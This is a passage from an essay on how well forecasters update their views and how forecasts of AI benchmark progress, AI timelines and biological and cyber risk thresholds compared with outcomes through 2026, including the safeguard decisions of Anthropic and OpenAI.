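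Forecasters produce this pattern if they move only part of the way to the forecast that the news justifies. Suppose news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 6%, but the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each month. Her forecast goes from 2% to 4%, then 5%, then 5.5%, so anyone who sees one rise can predict that the next will be half as large.

The test works only if all the forecasts concern the same event, such as inflation in one year. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, used such sequences from four major forecasters and their consensus. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked how inconsistent large, rapid changes would make them look. If so, the forecasters may have known more than they published. Nordhaus and Durlauf studied about 1,200 revisions, but all came from 1978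 to 1982, when a few large shocks such as the 1979 oil crisis affected many forecasts at once. The revisions therefore provide much less evidence than 1,200 unrelated ones would.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with the errors that remained after them. They fitted the equation

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast).

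If b is positive, outcomes tend to fall further in the direction in which the forecasters moved, so they should have moved more. For example, if they raise a forecast from 2% to 3% when the evidence justifies 4%, the outcome will on average be one point above the new forecast. The revision was also one point, so b is 1. In general, if forecasters move a fraction G of the way, then

b = (1 − G) / G.

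A b of 0.5 means forecasters moved two-thirds of the way, and a negative b means they moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the method to professional forecasters and other groups in the United States and elsewhere and found widespread signs of slow adjustment.

### Why a group can lag when its members do not

A group's average forecast can have a positive b even if no member of the group reacted too little. Suppose a hundred forecasters expect 2% inflation, and each then sees a different noisy indicator. The indicators average 4%, but any one of them could be badly wrong, so each forecaster correctly moves only halfway towards her own, and the average forecast rises to 3%. The average of the hundred indicators is much more reliable than any single one, so inflation will probably be close to 4%. The average forecast moved too little, even though each forecaster made the best use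 of the one indicator she saw.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news while the consensus underreacts. Economists still disagree about whether individuals overreact. Jeff Fuhrer found that individual respondents significantly underreacted in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers.

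The Metaculus community date and the median answer in LEAP are also group forecasts. If the members have different information, the group's forecast can drift in one direction even when each member revises correctly. The drift that Yudkowsky complained about is therefore weaker evidence against individual Metaculus forecasters than against the community forecast. Someone who sees a group forecast move may have reason to set their own slightly further in the same direction. But forecasters on a public platform can see the community's forecast and learn from it, which should reduce the drift. The Metaculus test described earlier found only slight momentum, and only on the questions with the most predictions.

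### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. They measure movement by squaring each change in a forecaster's probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero when she is certain. If she revises correctly, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

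The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left-hand side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The average of q is p by conservation of expected evidence, so the right-hand side averages zero. The forecaster from the earlier example, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 42%, passes this test.

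| The model turns out to be | Probability | New credence | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scary smart | 80% | 50% | 0.0064 | −0.0064 |
| Not scary smart | 20% | 10% | 0.1024 | 0.1536 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |

In the more likely case, the forecaster revises her forecast and becomes slightly less certain, so a critic who saw only that case might think she had moved for no good reason. In the rare case, her uncertainty falls by more than her forecast moves, so on average across the two cases, the movement equals the fall in uncertainty.

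If she will eventually learn the answer, her expected total movement equals her initial uncertainty, which is never more than 0.25. If she starts at 50%, she therefore has at most a 5% chance of a total above 2.07. She would need 52 moves of 20 points each to exceed that, though Augenblick and Rabin suspect the true limit is nearer 1.31, or 33 such moves. On a single question, the test can detect only wild swings and can never reject a series of very small moves.

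With many questions, the test can detect much milder faults. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 for the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and 64% of the volunteers moved too much. Among the more active forecasters, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so it seems to be a stable habit. Careless or random entries would also look like excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin think it implausible that they explain the whole result, because forecasters near 50% would have had to misstate their beliefs by about 13 percentage points.

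Betting markets came much closer to the standard. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved 4.6% too much during sports matches, or 1.2% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. A computer program's estimates of each team's chance of winning during baseball games moved about 7% too little.

### Faults the movement test can miss

The movement test and the calibration check that Lewis suggested detect different mistakes. A forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of news can be perfectly calibrated if she judges each item correctly. Her forecasts will still swing back and forth for as long as news arrives, and only the movement test will detect that.

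The movement test is poor at detecting a bad starting estimate, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Carlsmith worry about. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who revised correctly but began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%. With 100 questions, the movement test flagged them only 6% of the time, about its false-alarm rate. A simpler test, which checks whether the changes average zero, flagged them 52% of the time. Forecasters who react perfectly to news about AI but began with too low a probability of rapid progress could therefore pass the movement test.

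Forecast dates are even harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be very likely for a rational forecaster in some situation. Suppose she reports the average of all the dates on which AI might reach a threshold, weighted by probability. If she moves one percentage point of probability to a date a thousand years later, her average moves by ten years. She could therefore go back and forth between 2035 and 2045 many times without changing her beliefs much. Forecasters usually publish medians instead, but these are no easier to test, because even a rational forecaster may expect her median to move. To test whether AI forecasters revise well, researchers therefore need probabilities for fixed claims, such as that AI will reach the threshold by the end of 2030.

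Researchers would also need many questions, because Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test unless total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would be expected to take 12 questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%, if they run until people learn the answer. AI questions are so closely related that they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Researchers needn't wait until 2030 to use the test, because the equality holds over any period. LEAP could apply it by asking the same people for the same probabilities each year.

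### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested whether people's mistakes depend on the strength of the evidence. They told 500 online participants how many diamonds and spades were in each of two decks. The computer chose a deck at random and drew one card from it, and the participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. Some cards justified a move from 50% to only 50.5%, while others justified a move to 95%.

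Participants moved too far when the card justified a probability below 60%, and not far enough when it justified more than about 67%. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. If S is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds it justifies, then the strength that participants perceived was roughly

0.88 × S^0.76.

With this formula, a typical person moves to about 54% when a card justifies 52.5%, but only to about 83% when a card justifies 90%. Her estimate is correct when the card justifies about 64%. Augenblick and colleagues think people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely and so treat weak and strong evidence as if it were closer to average. Participants who scored better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and people improved with practice.

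This may explain why psychologists long regarded underreaction as the usual error. A survey of 21 papers on simple experiments of this kind listed more than 500 conditions, and none used evidence that justified a probability below 60%.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in real markets. They could not observe the strength of the evidence directly there, so they assumed that news is usually weak when the outcome is far away and stronger when it is near. In betting on five sports, prices moved too much early in a match and too little towards the end, so the near-perfect average on Betfair combined two opposite errors. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, implied probabilities that moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired, and about the right amount or too little after that.

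Most weekly news about AI is weak evidence of whether AI will reach a threshold by 2030. If the pattern holds for AI forecasters, they will tend to overreact to each benchmark score and underreact to the rare result that ought to settle an argument. They would then need to revise their forecasts only partially after a benchmark score, but fully after a decisive result.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Under the simplest assumptions, and on the faster of two trends, METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 justified a move from 50% to about 56%. The formula predicts that a typical person would move to 57%, which is a small error. Such errors could add up over dozens of news items, but participants who saw three cards at once gave each card less weight than when they saw one alone. Participants also knew exactly what was in the decks, whereas AI forecasters have to judge for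 themselves how strong a piece of evidence is, which is often what they disagree about.

### Small steps and accuracy

The best-known evidence for moving gradually also comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters who worked alone on some or all of 481 geopolitical questions. They measured how often and how far each forecaster revised on half of her questions, and compared this with her accuracy on the other half, so that no question's outcome could affect both measurements.

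The average forecaster made an initial forecast and one revision, and revisions averaged 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, and their revisions averaged 11 points. Atanasov and colleagues divided the 515 forecasters into four groups and reported each group's average Brier score (lower is better).

| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
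| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

The forecasters who made small, frequent revisions were the most accurate by a wide margin. Forecasters who often re-entered an old forecast unchanged scored slightly worse than others who revised as often and by as much.

Forecasters who revised in small steps and forecasters who revised frequently both tended to be more accurate, but for different reasons. Those who took small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. By the last third of the time a question was open, the size of a person's revisions no longer predicted their accuracy. Frequent revisers started out no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They also read more of the news that the tournament's website linked to.

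Atanasov and colleagues tested whether smaller steps would have helped by recalculating every forecaster's accuracy with all her revisions scaled up or down. Making revisions 30% smaller made final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while making them 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones. A forecaster who cut her revisions after reading about the success of small steps would therefore probably have become less accurate.

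Atanasov and colleagues also applied the movement test and found that people in the same tournament moved too much on average, though those who took small steps showed almost no excess movement. This finding and the recalculation can both be true because the recalculation scored only each person's last forecast on a question, whereas the movement test counts every change. A forecaster who overreacts to weak news early and underreacts to strong news near the end would produce both results. The experiments with cards suggest that many people behave this way, but Atanasov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

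### Whether small steps cause accuracy

The tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several sources, and revise when news arrived. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%, and trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller on average. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's benefit, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%.

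But only the training was randomly assigned, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how the training worked. If it gave people better first forecasts, they would have been more accurate and would also have needed smaller revisions, even if revision size had no effect on accuracy. This explanation fits the other results, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should simply be advised to make small revisions. A better experiment would assign some forecasters to revise in smaller steps and keep everything else the same.

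### From 81 days to many years

Half of the tournament's questions lasted 81 days or less, but a question about an AI threshold may stay open for a decade. Tournament forecasters received scores on dozens of questions, so they could learn how far to trust their first estimates. Their small revisions showed confidence in those estimates, and their results usually justified it. Someone forecasting when AI will automate research has had almost no such feedback, so her small revisions could mean either that her first estimate was good or that she is just attached to it.

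The link between small steps and accuracy also varied with the type of question. About 73% of the tournament's questions were about whether something would change by a deadline, such as whether a leader would leave office, and ended with no change. Small downward steps are usually right on such questions, as in the earlier deadline example. On the remaining questions, the link was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few highly informative results. AI forecasting is similar when a laboratory releases a much stronger model after months of minor news.

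The benefit of frequent revision is more likely to carry over to AI forecasts, because it seems to come from taking in new information. But frequent revision was less strongly linked to accuracy among superforecasters, who already revised several times per question. A forecaster who reviews her AI threshold estimates once a year would probably gain from reviewing them every few months, but the tournament offers little evidence that daily review would help much.

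## Which way forecasts of AI progress have erred

Between 2021 and 2026, most forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would score on benchmarks. Company leaders more often erred in the other direction, expecting new abilities too soon. A forecaster who usually errs in one direction should adjust her next forecast to allow for it, but only if she has made the mistake on enough separate occasions that bad luck is unlikely to explain it.

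### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, but the best score had already reached 50.3% in June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from school to professional level, they expected 57.1% for the same date, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, and on one of them, which tests whether a vision model can correctly classify images altered to fool it, progress was slower than expected.

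The size of the error on MATH was partly luck. Google's Minerva model raised the best score from 7% to 50% in one step, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress, since Minerva reached a score they had expected three years later, in 2025.

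Steinhardt had been surprised too, so he published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus community did a little better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, even though their forecasts closed a month after his. Some forecasters corrected their bias after one bad year, but two results are too few to show that they corrected it by the right amount.

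The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts. Only 38 of its 172 questions had answers by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
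| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were especially low. Before they accounted for Minerva, they gave a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%.

Both groups overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate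 than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

### LEAP and the faster trend

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the LEAP panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so he also scored his own forecasts. The panel's figures for programming and time horizons in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

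| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
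| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Mostly 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |

(Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) The panel answered the question about time horizons between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when it published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed.

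The programming result is less certain than the others. The institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, not 53%, shortly after its survey closed. A reader pointed out that this benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time, so 33% meant five correct answers. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be from about 12% to 62%. On either figure, though, AI had already reached the score the median expert expected for 2030.

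Todd attributes his errors to being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too slow on all of the several questions where he had done this.

His other mistake was to think in percentage points. When steady progress multiplies a low score, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he considers his later forecasts more accurate.

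Some people forecast AI progress in 2025 well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, but they were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest. The respondents' median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a benchmark of machine-learning engineering. Their forecast was too low for a benchmark of everyday computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

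Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. This faster growth explains most of the error, since tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

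### The miss on mathematics

Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

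The researchers' median was therefore 28 years too late, but a median of 2054 does not mean that they thought 2026 impossible. Suppose a researcher believed that the hazard rate was the same every year. A 50% chance over 30 years then implies a chance over the first two years of

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%.

People who expected rapid progress gave similar odds. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027 because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that this forecast had failed, although on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous (Cotra, 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw this progress.

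### Forecasts that were too fast

In early 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges that this did not happen, though the share of code is hard to interpret. AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff adopted, yet some staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Anthropic also expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research gave this a 6% chance.

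Redwood Research underestimated the pace of progress. It predicted an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured one in May. A few months before making that prediction, Redwood Research had noted that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before, despite good arguments that it would be very fast, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August.

Other leaders have missed deadlines too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists twelve well-known public forecasts and had graded five of them by August 2026. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This record exaggerates the bias, because the website picks the most attention-grabbing forecasts and those with the earliest deadlines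 are graded first. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90% in August 2026.

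Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the scenario's 85%, but OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The scenario's writers expected reality to run somewhat behind it, because it described the path they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. But in November 2026 they were surprised by how much AI was speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated a speedup that the scenario did not reach until five months later. Under their fastest model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4%.

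Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory do not show the same bias as forecasts of benchmarks. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd notes that they were right. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons, estimated from other benchmarks, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Internal research is messier than METR's tasks, so this doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, but anyone who treated the two as equivalent would have greatly overestimated what AI could do at work.

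Before the recent surge, forecasters on Metaculus may have expected too much progress. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions that asked whether a development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were unrelated and the probabilities correct, there was only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. On 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight. Only two answers fell within the community's 50% intervals, compared with the eight or so that should have, so the forecasters were overconfident on these questions but not biased in one direction.

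*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a similar balance overall in 69 later questions, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that some of the overestimated quantities are very informative about AI. For example, the world's top supercomputers, whose power was one of these quantities, mostly run scientific simulations.

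### Why many misses can be one mistake

Forecasters who were wrong on dozens of AI questions may have made only a few separate mistakes, because the same few models set the top scores on most benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. A forecaster who underestimates how fast that level will rise will also underestimate scores on nearly all the benchmarks.

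Suppose one person had given the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the persuasion tournament. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000, and she would have to conclude that something was badly wrong with her method. But if AI could win gold at the Olympiad only in a world where it also did well on the other three tests, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The truth lies somewhere between. She has still done badly, but the evidence that she will do badly again is much weaker.

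A standard formula measures how much information related questions provide. If the errors on n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions count as 1.9 and 100 questions as 1.98. However many questions she adds, they never count as more than two.

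The same problem weakens the evidence that forecasters used to be too optimistic. Charles Dillon warned that one change in the pace of AI could decide many of his Metaculus questions, so the true chance of 11 or fewer was probably higher than 2.5%. The problem also affects the grading of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo get an average pace of 75% if they count every prediction separately, but 58% to 66% if they first group related predictions, which they think is the better method.

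Scoring only the questions that have been answered can make forecasters look as if they underestimated the pace of progress. A question about when something will happen stays open until it does, so the earliest developments are counted first. Dillon found that six of the seven Metaculus date questions that already had answers had come true earlier than forecasters expected, but the bias disappeared when he included the open questions. Of the five developments that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by the time of his analysis, only two had.

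Asking questions over a longer period helps with this problem much more than asking more of them at once, because the pace of AI progress has time to change. Ten questions in each of five years would reveal more about bias than fifty questions in one year. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of which kinds of forecaster do best.

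### How large a correction the record supports

Counted generously, forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks three times. In 2021 they failed to anticipate models like Minerva, in 2022 they underestimated the models of the next three years, and in 2025 many of them doubted that the faster trend would last. The first two errors overlap, because the superforecasters' first forecasts in 2022 also failed to anticipate Minerva.

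Three occasions justify a partial correction. Suppose the results fell, on average, at a forecaster's 80th percentile, when without bias they should average the 50th. Chance alone would give an average of three unrelated results a standard deviation of about 17 percentile points. If she began by thinking that her bias was probably small, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the shrinkage formula gives

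w = 15² / (15² + 17²) ≈ 0.44.

The forecaster should use about the 63rd percentile of her uncorrected forecast as her new median, because the correction moves her 44% of the way from the 50th percentile to the 80th. If she had twenty unrelated results with the same average, she would use the 75th percentile.

A forecaster should base any correction for past errors on her own record where she has one. Most LEAP panellists would have forecast better with a correction, but the people who forecast 40% on FrontierMath for 2025 had no error to correct on that benchmark, and shifting all their forecasts would have made their SWE-bench forecast worse. Todd and Steinhardt had both already adjusted after their first misses, so correcting again would count the same errors twice.

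Starting from the recent trend is often simpler, and individual forecasters in the persuasion tournament failed to beat it. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute used the trend to predict that AI systems would match superforecasters at forecasting in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The predicted date was a few months too late, but the result fell well within the interval.

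Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is a poor guide to whose views on larger risks to trust. In the persuasion tournament, the people who did best on short-term questions gave about the same chances of existential catastrophe as the rest. A forecaster who corrects for past underestimates of benchmark progress should therefore expect a model to reach a given score sooner, but the correction gives her no reason to change her estimate of how dangerous such a model would be.

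## Biological and cyber thresholds: what was forecast and what happened

Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI and biological weapons. They expected AI to match expert virologists on a written test only after 2030, but a model did so by April 2025. They also expected AI to help novices in a real laboratory far more than it did in summer 2025. Developers had to choose safeguards while this evidence was still coming in, and at first they could say only that they could not rule out dangerous abilities. The evidence on cyberattacks became much more direct in 2026.

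### The virologists' test

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if by early 2026 AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to identify what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

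According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the best team after 2030. Because the experts thought this would raise the risk so much, the researchers tested existing models with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. By April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could match the best team. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, good performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

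The institute says some of these capabilities arrived in the months after the survey. The respondents may therefore have judged the models of the day correctly but expected better ones to take longer than they did. But anyone who still said "after 2030" in May 2025 was wrong, because models already had the capability by then.

A forecaster can allow for this mistake by giving some probability to "already". Suppose that in March 2025 she gives a 10% chance that an existing model can match the virologists, a 40% chance that one will first do so between then and the end of 2030, and a 50% chance of later or never. Her median date is the end of 2030. If a test shows that an existing model can do it, her date moves nearly six years in a day. If the test shows that none can, her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 40/90, or 44%. The two results balance:

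0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%.

The large revision is consistent with probability theory, and she should make it in full. She could also have tested the best existing model before publishing a date, which would have taken much less time than waiting until 2030.

It is less clear how far a forecaster should revise her estimate of the danger. Suppose she held all the experts' median figures, with an estimate of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if there was a match. She could then have given at most a 20% chance of a match by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. On learning of the match, she should have moved to 1.5%, unless she also learned something about the test. She might have assumed that any model able to pass it would be a very capable laboratory assistant. If a model passes years early and still seems to be of limited practical use, the test was easier than she thought, and a smaller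 revision is reasonable.

In a survey taken after o3's result, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3% among 77 forecasters. They were a different group, and their question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, there is no sign that forecasters in general had moved to 1.5%.

Some of them may have been counting on safeguards. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A developer can put only the first of these safeguards in place by itself.

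*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures by a different method, combining historical cases with expert judgement. It considers AI that helps an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on rare, very large disasters.

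### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that future models would soon be near or past its lower biological threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. It decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next top model whether or not the model needed them. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 required these safeguards but could not rule it out, and that it might return to weaker ones if further tests were reassuring. Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

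OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without extensive safeguards. In August, OpenAI gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5 and again said it lacked definitive evidence.

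Companies end up in this position because many of their tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. It runs a test that 99% of models above the threshold and half of those below it would pass.

| Result | Probability | Credence that the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 40% | 0.5% |
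| Passes | 60% | 33% |

If the model fails the test, the company can practically rule out that it has crossed the threshold. If it passes, it probably still hasn't crossed, but the company can no longer rule that out. Safeguards may still be justified. If they cost a twentieth as much as the harm they would prevent in a model that had crossed, they are worth having whenever the company puts the chance that the model has crossed above 5%.

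Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, which settled forecasts about whether it would. But the company acted while still unsure whether its model could help a novice make a weapon, so outsiders forecasting that capability should have revised their forecasts only partially.

A company can also assign a rating well after its models reach the capability. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, found that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. The model scored no higher than previous models on a set of virology questions from SecureBio. OpenAI's stated reason for the rating was that its earlier models had been on the verge of High, and several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over the threshold. For example, if each of five models is 10% better than the last, the fifth is 61% better than the starting point.

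Anthropic has since become more confident that its models reach its lower threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" the model as having the capability, and it used the same wording for Claude Opus 5. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it judged the model to have the capability.

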